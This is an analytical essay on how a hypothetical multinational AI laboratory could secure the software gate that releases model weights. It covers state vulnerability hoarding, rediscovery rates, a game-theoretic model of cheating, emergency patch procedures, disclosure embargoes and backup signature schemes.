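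In Britain, a panel of technical experts from the intelligence agencies considers each flaw first. A board with members from other departments then considers it, and a committee chaired by the head of the NCSC oversees the process, according to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019*. They start by assuming that disclosure serves the national interest. IPCO's *The Equities Process* states that keeping a flaw requires "a clear and overriding national security benefit". An independent commissioner has had a legal duty to oversee the process since December 2022. Officials review each decision within twelve months, according to ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community*. Australia also discloses flaws by default, with exceptions for intelligence, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Responsible release principles*.

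SecurityWeek found a gap in the American and British processes, which each exempt flaws that the other country has shared. If A and B had a similar arrangement, they could trade flaws in the gate and neither would consider disclosing them.

These processes would probably favour secrecy more for the gate than for ordinary software. A government that hides a flaw in Windows leaves its own hospitals and banks exposed. The gate runs in one building, so hiding a flaw in it endangers the agreement but puts few of the government's own citizens at risk.

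China collects flaws found by companies as well as by its own agencies. A regulation in force since September 2021 requires companies doing business there to report flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of finding them. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) found that the ministry shares these reports with the police ministry and a national response centre, whose partners include a regional office of China's main civilian intelligence service. Researchers may not publish a flaw before a fix exists unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the ministry. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* still lists the 48-hour deadline.

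The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud division for six months, apparently because the company hadn't promptly reported Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a common logging program. The Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022) notes that the legal basis for the suspension is unclear. If a member of the laboratory had a similar law, a company auditing the gate might have to report a flaw to its own government before telling the other members.

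### EternalBlue

The US National Security Agency (NSA) built a tool called EternalBlue to exploit a flaw in how Windows computers share files. The agency reportedly used it for more than five years. It told Microsoft about the flaw only after a group called the Shadow Brokers had obtained the tool, according to Lawfare.

In March 2017, Microsoft released a fix for the vulnerability used by EternalBlue, a hacking tool the US government had built for its own use. The Shadow Brokers published the tool in April. In May, the WannaCry attack used it to lock more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. The NotPetya attack also used it in June, and the White House estimated the damage at $10 billion. The US government blamed WannaCry on North Korea and NotPetya on Russia, both rivals of the United States.

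Ian Levy, then technical director of the NCSC, told reporters that Britain would "almost certainly" have disclosed such a flaw, because attackers could use it in a self-spreading program (Bailiwick Express). Attackers couldn't use a flaw in the gate that way, so this argument for disclosure wouldn't apply.

Theft would still be a risk. If A kept a flaw secret and a criminal group stole A's notes, the group could use the flaw to take the weights from A as well as from everyone else. The NSA's timing is also discouraging, because a state has the strongest reason to report a flaw when it learns that somebody else has it, and that may be too late to protect the gate.

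### How often someone else finds the same flaw

A secret flaw becomes worthless once somebody else reports it and the members fix it. Two studies in 2017 estimated how often people independently find the same flaw: *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research institute RAND, and *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris.

| | RAND | Herr, Schneier and Morris |
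|---|---|---|
| Data | 207 exploits, mostly for flaws unknown to the public, that a private group had collected over 14 years | More than 4,300 flaws in software such as Chrome, Firefox and Android |
| What counts as rediscovery | An outsider publicly discloses the flaw | A second person reports the flaw independently |
| Rediscovered within a year | About 5.7% | 15–20% |

The estimates differ partly because the studies examined different kinds of flaws. RAND's group kept flaws it could turn into working attacks, and had little reason to keep any it expected others to find soon. The other study used developers' records of reported flaws, many of them in products that many people search for flaws and whose developers pay rewards for reports.

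RAND's study couldn't count outsiders who found a flaw and kept quiet. Herr and colleagues relied on developers to record duplicate reports, but people usually stop reporting a flaw once it has been fixed. Neither study could measure how many flaws two governments were both hiding.

RAND's figure is probably the better guide to the flaws a state would hoard, since the state would also choose ones that are hard to find. But five governments would search the gate much more thoroughly than the public searches most software, which would raise the rate.

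### AI systems that find flaws in bulk

Both studies predate AI systems that can search software for flaws on a large scale. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, for this purpose. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. By June the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). In October, The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) put the project's total at at least 129,000 verified flaws.

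Fixes have not kept up with findings. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) tracked 37,966 findings reported by Anthropic, which had marked only 217 of them as fixed. Schneier had already complained in June, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, that the company released too little detail for outsiders to check its claims. He also disputed that Mythos finds flaws better than other models.

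Government institutes have provided less evidence. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview in a simulation and couldn't say for sure whether it would succeed against well-defended systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*.

Across the industry, public vulnerability disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Google's figures in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026). Half of the flaws that AI had probably found would let an attacker run programs on someone else's machine, compared with 26% of the others. Google's researchers think this is largely because people point AI at the most sensitive software.

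AI affects hoarding in two opposite ways. If A uses a model to find a flaw and C can use the same model, C may find the flaw a week later. But A can also replace a lost flaw more quickly. HackerOne's *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery* suggests why the balance depends on the software. Fixing one flaw improves a program that has six, but hardly matters in one that has 6,000. The gate should be small enough to have few flaws, though the firmware beneath it may have many.

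Better models could also give one state an advantage in finding vulnerabilities. The laboratory's own unreleased model might be the best in the world at this, and state A hosts it. The members should run the model on the gate's code together and give all five states the complete results.

Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, and Jason Healey argue in *After the Flood* (2026) that the US must change how it decides which flaws to keep secret. The US government has launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate the response to flaws that AI finds. Experts told Geller (*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, 2026) that the government's promises were overblown, but that the programme could help organisations decide what to fix first. The laboratory shouldn't let one member run its equivalent of Gold Eagle, because that member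 would learn of every flaw first.

### When cheating pays

Aarne and Petrie model the decision to cheat as a game between two powers. In the laboratory, these could be A and the other four states acting together. The model uses four quantities:

- **U(C)** is the value of continued cooperation, which they set to 1.
- **U(W)** is the value of winning an AI race, compared with cooperation.
- **P(doom)** is the probability that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe for both sides.
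- **P(W|D)** is the probability that the first side to cheat wins the race that follows.

Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both have a value of 0. Once one side detects cheating, it abandons the agreement too. Cooperation is stable if cheating has an expected value below 1:

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

For example, Aarne and Petrie set U(W) to 1.5 and P(doom) to 0.1. Cooperation then holds if P(W|D) is below 1 / (1.5 × 0.9), or 0.74, so member A would need nearly three-to-one odds of winning before cheating made sense. The threshold is sensitive to U(W) and falls to 0.56 if winning is worth 2.

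They also state that cooperation is stable whatever the value of P(W|D) if P(doom) is greater than 1/U(W). The correct threshold is 1 − 1/U(W). P(W|D) can't exceed 1, so the worst case is:

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) < 1

P(doom) > 1 − 1/U(W)

The two thresholds are equal only when U(W) is 2. If U(W) is 4, the paper's threshold is 0.25 and the correct one is 0.75. With a P(doom) of 0.3 and a 90% chance of winning, cheating would then be worth 4 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 2.5, even though cooperation counts as stable under the paper's rule.

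A hidden flaw raises a cheat's chance of winning, P(W|D), because it delays detection. Quick detection keeps that chance close to 50%, but rivals who don't notice the cheating continue to obey the rules while the cheat pulls ahead. Aarne and Petrie worry most about software and firmware flaws, because a state could exploit one on many chips at once instead of tampering with each by hand.

The rediscovery rates can be added to this model. Suppose A has a 50% chance of winning if the others discover its flaw within two years, and a 95% chance if they don't:

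P(W|D) = 0.5 + 0.45 × (chance that the flaw stays secret for two years)

The table keeps U(W) at 1.5 and P(doom) at 0.1. The 50% rate is an invented figure for intensive joint searching.

| Chance of rediscovery each year | Flaw stays secret for two years | P(W\|D) | Value of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND) | 89% | 0.90 | 1.22 |
| 20% (top of Herr and colleagues' range) | 64% | 0.79 | 1.06 |
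| 50% | 25% | 0.61 | 0.83 |

Cheating benefits A at either of the published rediscovery rates but not at 50%. The break-even rate is about 27% a year, counting only rediscoveries that somebody reports, because A's flaw still works if D finds it and hides it too.

The model probably understates the temptation to cheat. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would rather lose to a human rival than suffer a catastrophe. If losing is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the threshold for P(W|D) drops from 0.74 to 0.68. The model also treats cheating as a single yes-or-no choice. A state that hides a flaw hasn't yet broken the limits on AI and can wait to see whether it needs to, so hiding the flaw is much easier to justify at home than using it.

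### A duty to disclose

The treaty could require any state that finds a flaw in the enforcement software to report it to all five members within 48 hours. China's reporting deadline is the same, but under the treaty every member would receive the report at the same time. Members would keep the flaw confidential until they had a fix, because attackers can act soon after a flaw becomes public. Google saw attackers exploit one flaw, originally found by an AI agent, within four days of its public disclosure.

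A duty to report vulnerabilities would be very hard to verify. Inspectors can count chips, but they can't show that a state doesn't know about a flaw, since one person can simply remember it. If a member is caught knowing about an unreported flaw, it can say it found the flaw yesterday. Its auditors may truthfully say they have reported everything, while an intelligence agency they have never dealt with studies the same public code.

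Most evidence would come too late. The gate's records might show that somebody had used the flaw, or a whistleblower or thief might reveal A's files. A state can publish a hash of its findings to prove later that it knew about a flaw by a certain date, but a hash can't prove that it didn't know.

Governments would probably refuse a duty that covered shared components such as processors and operating systems, because flaws in these are also useful outside the laboratory. Even asking the other members to replace a component would hint that something was wrong with it. But if the duty covers only the gate's own code, A can keep a firmware flaw for spying and later use it on the gate.

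The duty to report flaws would still be useful because it would make silence a clear violation, which gives officials who disagree with the secrecy a reason to speak up. The members could also offer an amnesty to a state that reports a flaw late but hasn't used it. Without one, a state that has already hidden a flaw has good reason to keep hiding it. An amnesty makes it less risky to hoard a flaw for a short time, so the treaty could limit how often each state may claim one.

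### Rewards and joint searches

Rewards for reporting flaws work better on individuals than on governments. A few million dollars might persuade an independent researcher to report a flaw instead of selling it, but it wouldn't persuade a state that values the weights at billions.

A reward could also tempt a programmer to plant a flaw and have a friend find it. The members should therefore investigate how each flaw entered the code and refuse to pay for any that a programmer or reviewer helped to introduce. They would also need to filter out bad reports. VulnCheck found that curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner. To filter reports, the laboratory could require a working demonstration of each flaw on a test copy of the gate.

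Continuous joint searching addresses hoarding more directly because it shortens the time a flaw stays secret. At the end of each month, every team could commit to its list of findings and then reveal it, as with the rebuilds. A would have to decide what to leave out before it knew what the others had found. If C reported a flaw that A had omitted, the flaw would no longer be secret. A single omission wouldn't prove that A had hidden the flaw, since its team might have missed it, but repeated omissions would attract suspicion.

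The lists also allow a rough estimate of how many flaws remain. Suppose C finds 12 flaws, D finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. D has found half of C's flaws, so it has probably found about half of all the flaws:

estimated total = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together they have found 16 flaws, which leaves about four to be found. The estimate assumes that the teams search independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. Real flaws vary in difficulty, and two teams using the same AI model will tend to find the same ones. Both make the estimate too low, so the members should use different models and treat the result as a minimum.

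### Separate versions and smaller code

The members could also have two teams write separate versions of the gate from the same specification, and release the weights only if both versions agree. A would then need a flaw in each. If A had a 20% chance of knowing of a flaw in each version, and the chances were independent, it would have a 4% chance of knowing of flaws in both. If A exploited a flaw in only one, the versions would disagree, which would alert the other members.

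Programmers' mistakes aren't fully independent, though. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 people write the same program separately, then ran each version on a million test cases. Several versions failed on the same case far more often than chance would explain. Two gates written with help from the same AI model might share even more mistakes. They would also share any error in the specification, as two processors from rival blocs would.

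Less code leaves fewer places for flaws. Suppose programmers leave an average of one exploitable flaw in every 10,000 lines, scattered at random. A gate of 50,000 lines would have five flaws on average and a 0.7% chance of having none. A gate of 5,000 lines would have 0.5 on average and a 61% chance of having none, and it would also be much easier to prove correct.

The members can't shrink the processor's firmware in the same way. If they make the gate very secure, a state looking for a vulnerability to keep secret will probably search the firmware instead, and the other members may not have its source code.

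## Emergency patches

Suppose an auditor in C discovers that a malformed expiry date in a request makes the gate skip counting signatures. Any member that learns of the flaw could take the weights within minutes. Approving a fix through the ordinary process takes days or weeks, because it requires an audit, five rebuilds, signatures and a waiting period.

C also has to be careful whom it tells about the flaw. The other members need the details to check a fix, but someone could use the same details to attack the gate. Publishing a fix also reveals the flaw, because anyone can compare the old code with the new, and AI tools make that quick. Machines still running the old version are then at greater risk until they are updated.

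### From discovery to repair

In this example, the gate in A and the machine in D both use the faulty code, and D's machine needs it to check orders to copy the weights elsewhere. Both machines need regular licences from the key servers. The members have made these licences last an hour instead of a day so that they can shut the machines down quickly.

| Time | Event | Who knows the details | Gate in A | Machine in D |
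|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | C's auditor finds the flaw | C | Exposed | Exposed |
| Monday 10:00 | C calls a suspension without giving details, and the key servers stop renewing licences | C | Exposed | Exposed |
| Monday 11:00 | The last licences expire | C | Closed | Closed |
| Monday 12:00 | C sends the details to A, B, D and E at the same moment | All five | Closed | Closed |
| Tuesday 12:00 | Programmers finish a fix, and auditors start checking the changed lines | All five | Closed | Closed |
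| Wednesday 18:00 | The rebuilds match, four states sign, and the log accepts version 5 | All five | Closed | Closed |
| Thursday 20:00 | Version 5 has passed its tests on a spare server | All five | Fixed | Closed |
| Friday 12:00 | D's machine restarts with version 5 | All five | Fixed | Fixed |
| Two weeks later | The members publish the details | Everyone | Fixed | Fixed |

The machines are exposed for two hours after the discovery, and only C knows how to attack them. If C had sent the details at noon on Monday without a suspension, all five states could have attacked the gate for 80 hours and D's machine for 96.

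The flaw is as old as the faulty code, so another state may already have exploited it. The members should search the gate's records for malformed dates before reopening it. If the flaw also lets A disable the licence check, guards from several states would have to disconnect the machines by hand.

### Closing the gate first

Once the gate is closed, a slow repair delays the members but doesn't put the weights at further risk. The members then have time for a proper audit and all five rebuilds.

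State C needs to be able to order a suspension on its own, because it might have to reveal the flaw to persuade a second state. But state B could use the same power to keep a new model from state D during a trade dispute. The treaty could limit each state to two unilateral suspensions a year, of up to 72 hours each. One state could then close the gate for at most six days a year, and all five together for at most 30.

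When the state calls the suspension, it should also publish a hash of its description of the flaw, then show the description to the other members as soon as the machines close. If a second state confirms the flaw, the machines stay closed until four states sign to reopen them. Two states can already block new releases, but this rule would also let them stop D from running a model it already has. D's machine could instead keep running with its outside connection cut, while witnesses guard it.

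### Smaller majorities and filters

Letting three states approve urgent fixes would save little time once the gate is closed, and it would let those states install a backdoor by calling it a repair. Limiting them to small fixes wouldn't prevent this, because changing a single number could be enough to create a backdoor.

Three states could safely choose from emergency measures that all the members have audited in advance, such as switching off an optional feature or raising the minimum firmware version. They could also be allowed to add restrictions. A machine can enforce this limit if the fix is a separate filter in front of the unchanged gate:

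accepted requests = requests version 4 accepts ∩ requests the filter accepts

The symbol ∩ means that a request must be in both sets. Even a malicious filter can't make the gate accept a request that version 4 would refuse, if the filter runs in isolation and can only return yes or no. In C's example, the filter would reject any request with a malformed date.

A faction could write a filter that rejects every request naming D as the destination, which would delay D but wouldn't release any weights. More dangerously, it could write a filter that misses the flaw, use it to justify reopening a suspended gate, and then attack. Reopening should therefore always require four signatures.

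Filters can't stop an attack that bypasses them, such as one on the server's memory. They also shouldn't block messages that revoke a stolen key, because doing so would weaken the gate.

### Expiry and later review

An emergency measure could expire after 14 days unless the members confirm it through ordinary approval. If it expires, the gate should close, since returning to version 4 would restore a known flaw. A faction might try to make a temporary restriction permanent by renewing it every 14 days, so renewals should also need ordinary approval.

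Expiry limits how long a restriction lasts, but it doesn't protect against a patch that loosens the rules, because someone could copy the weights out on the first day. A review afterwards has the same weakness. If A, B and C install a backdoor on Monday and auditors find it on Friday, the members can punish them but can't recover any weights already taken.

Review works better for suspensions and filters, which the members can undo. A state that couldn't show a real flaw might lose its right to call suspensions for a year. The rules could be combined like this:

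| Emergency measure | States needed | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend the machines | 1 | 72 hours |
| Keep them suspended after confirming a flaw | 2 | Until four states sign to reopen them |
| Add a filter or use an audited emergency measure | 3 | 14 days, then the gate closes |
| Change the program or reopen a suspended machine | 4 | None |

### The CrowdStrike outage

The security company CrowdStrike showed in July 2024 how much damage an untested restriction can do. Its software watches Windows computers for attacks, and the company regularly sends it small files describing new threats. On 19 July, one of these files crashed Windows because the software expected 21 values, received only 20, and read beyond the end of the list. CrowdStrike's automatic checker had a bug that let the file through.

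CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Many couldn't start properly, so technicians had to repair them by hand. Customers could delay new versions of the program itself, but the threat files went to everyone at once. CrowdStrike later introduced staged distribution for those files too.

A filter for the gate would be a similar kind of update, so it needs a trial on the spare server even in an emergency. An hour might be enough to catch a crash like CrowdStrike's, which happened as soon as computers loaded the file. The members should also update the key servers one at a time, because a bad update that disabled two of them would stop the gate from restarting.

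### Embargoes and who learns first

Software companies usually handle a serious flaw under an embargo, in which the finder tells the developers privately and both agree on a date to publish the fix and the details together. A private mailing list for makers of Linux distributions allows embargoes of at most 14 days, because long ones tend to leak.

The disclosure of Meltdown and Spectre, two processor flaws, shows what can go wrong. Google researchers told chip makers about the flaws in June 2017, and the companies planned to publish them on 9 January 2018. Outsiders guessed the problem from changes to the public Linux code, so the companies had to publish six days early. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Intel had told some customers, including Chinese companies, before it told the US government.

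B's chip maker might likewise tell its large customers about a firmware flaw before telling C. Its contract with the laboratory should require it to tell all five members no later than it tells any other customer or government.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act could complicate this. Since 11 September 2026, it has required manufacturers to report any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about it, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix being available. The reports go to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team normally passes them to its counterparts in other EU countries, but can delay this for security reasons.

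If B's company sells the same chips in Europe, some governments could therefore learn of an exploited flaw before C does. While the law was being negotiated, security specialists objected that collecting reports of unpatched flaws would create a target for spies. The reporting duty is only three months old, so it is too early to tell whether the early warnings speed up repairs or help attackers. The duty wouldn't cover the flaw C's auditor found unless somebody was already exploiting it.

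Even a vague warning can reveal a lot about the flaw behind it. On 2 December 2026, the NSA told operators of sensitive government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. It gave them a list of algorithms to look for. From that list, Valsorda (2026) inferred in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that somebody had probably broken or seriously weakened 256-bit elliptic curves, which are commonly used for digital signatures. Hurst (2026) was less sure in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, because the agency's older guidance already favoured other algorithms.

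The laboratory's suspension notices should use the same wording every time and name no component. Occasional unannounced drills would make it harder to tell whether a suspension meant somebody had found a flaw. During an embargo, the members could log only the hash of the fix and publish the code later.

### When signatures can be forged

The NSA's warning concerned the hardest kind of emergency for the laboratory, a weakness in the mathematics behind the signatures. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and did not name the algorithms. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses didn't affect the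 main US post-quantum standards. They plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that officials feared China might steal the work, and that it was unclear whether every company had paused. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026) reported that the agency was considering sweeping restrictions. On 8 December, the NSA disputed the reports that it had requested a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).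 Anthropic and OpenAI argued in their statement that slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

Governments learned of the weaknesses at different times. According to VandeHei, the companies and the US government held private talks in the summer. The chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC told reporters that the agency heard from its American partners through classified channels (Martin, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, 2026). Most others had to rely on the public warning. Soghoian complained that the experts who knew more were sworn to secrecy (*Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, 2026).

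If A gets a head start like this and can calculate private keys from public keys, it can sign releases in the names of C, D and E, approve its own software and forge the witnesses' signatures on the log. It can also forge the chip maker's certificates and make an ordinary computer look like the gate. The other states' key servers would then send that computer their shares.

The attestation keys might be especially hard to replace. Intel's reports have used P-256, one of the curves Valsorda suspects, while AMD's have used the larger P-384. Hurst advises buyers to ask whether a device can change the algorithm it uses to check its firmware, since doing so may require replacing the circuit board.

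### A second signature scheme

The members couldn't safely repair broken signatures with an update that relied on the same signatures, because A could forge an update too. They need a second scheme, based on different mathematics, before the first one fails. Each state would create a key for each scheme when the laboratory opens, and officials would exchange the public keys in person. Every approval would need both signatures:

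valid approval = valid signature under scheme 1 AND valid signature under scheme 2

If each scheme has a 10% chance of failing within ten years, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1%. If the gate accepted either signature alone, the chance that an attacker could forge an approval would be 1 − 0.9², or 19%. Accepting a backup signature as an alternative therefore makes the gate less secure. Similarly, Hurst points out that adding a new root key for certificates doesn't protect a computer that still trusts the old one.

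Requiring both signatures protects C even if nobody tells it that scheme 1 has failed. When the members do find out, they can change over in six steps:

1. Suspend the machines.
2. Create a new key for each state under a third scheme, and sign it with that state's scheme 2 key.
3. Approve a new root file that replaces scheme 1 with scheme 3. The old rules still require both signatures, so A can't forge this approval without also breaking scheme 2.
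4. Compare every state's copy of the log, and have the witnesses sign the agreed version under schemes 2 and 3.
5. Install the new root file on the gate, the key servers and D's machine, and make them refuse approvals that rely on scheme 1.
6. Check the attestation hardware, and reopen the machines.

The chip maker has to cooperate in the last step, because the members can't add a signature scheme to its chips themselves. If suitable chips aren't ready, officials from four states could inspect the gate's server and enter their key shares by hand. They would then depend on guards instead of attestation until new chips arrived.

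The two signature schemes must have different mathematical foundations. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme based on mathematical structures called lattices. ML-DSA, the main US standard for post-quantum signatures, also uses lattices. In November, Anthropic published a new quantum attack on some lattice problems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that the attack required far too much computation to threaten current standards but might improve. The group recommended combining schemes with different foundations and making each one easy to replace.

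The laboratory could pair ML-DSA with SLH-DSA, which relies only on hash functions. SLH-DSA signatures are large, but even at the highest security levels, the two signatures from each of the five states would total only about 170 kilobytes.

A state that claims to have broken a signature scheme could prove it without revealing how. D would generate a new key pair, keep the private key secret and send the claimant the public key and a random message. If the claimant returned a valid signature on the message, the members would know that it could forge signatures. This test would also expose a false alarm, although a real attack might be too slow or expensive to demonstrate in time.

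### Recorded messages and broken hashes

A new signature scheme doesn't protect secrets that have already been sent. A can record the encrypted key shares as they cross its network. If it later breaks that encryption, it can rebuild the decryption key and decrypt any copy of the weights it has kept. Changing the key afterwards would protect only new models. The members therefore need to encrypt the shares with two independent methods from the start.

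A broken hash function would cause different problems. Suppose A can create two programs with the same hash but can't match the hash of a program somebody else wrote. A could then submit a harmless program for approval and run a malicious one with the same hash. Every signature, log entry and measurement would match. Attackers used this method to forge a Microsoft certificate for Flame, a spy program discovered in 2012. They exploited MD5, a hash function that researchers had broken in 2004.

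The members could make such pairs harder to prepare by freezing the source code and then putting a jointly generated random number at the start of the program. A couldn't calculate a matching pair in advance without knowing the number. The members should also record each file's hash under two unrelated functions, such as SHA-256 and SHA-3, and require both to match. If one function failed, they could still identify every approved program with the other. But the attestation hardware has to support both functions, or A could exploit the weak one there.

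The members should rehearse a full changeover every year on the spare server. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the NSA's advisory also stressed that being able to replace cryptography matters as much as its strength. Large organisations find this difficult. Hurst notes that US agencies had until December 2009 to start signing their internet domain records, and some federal domains are still unsigned. The laboratory has only a few machines, so a rehearsal could cover them all and identify any that can't change algorithms while there is still time to replace them.
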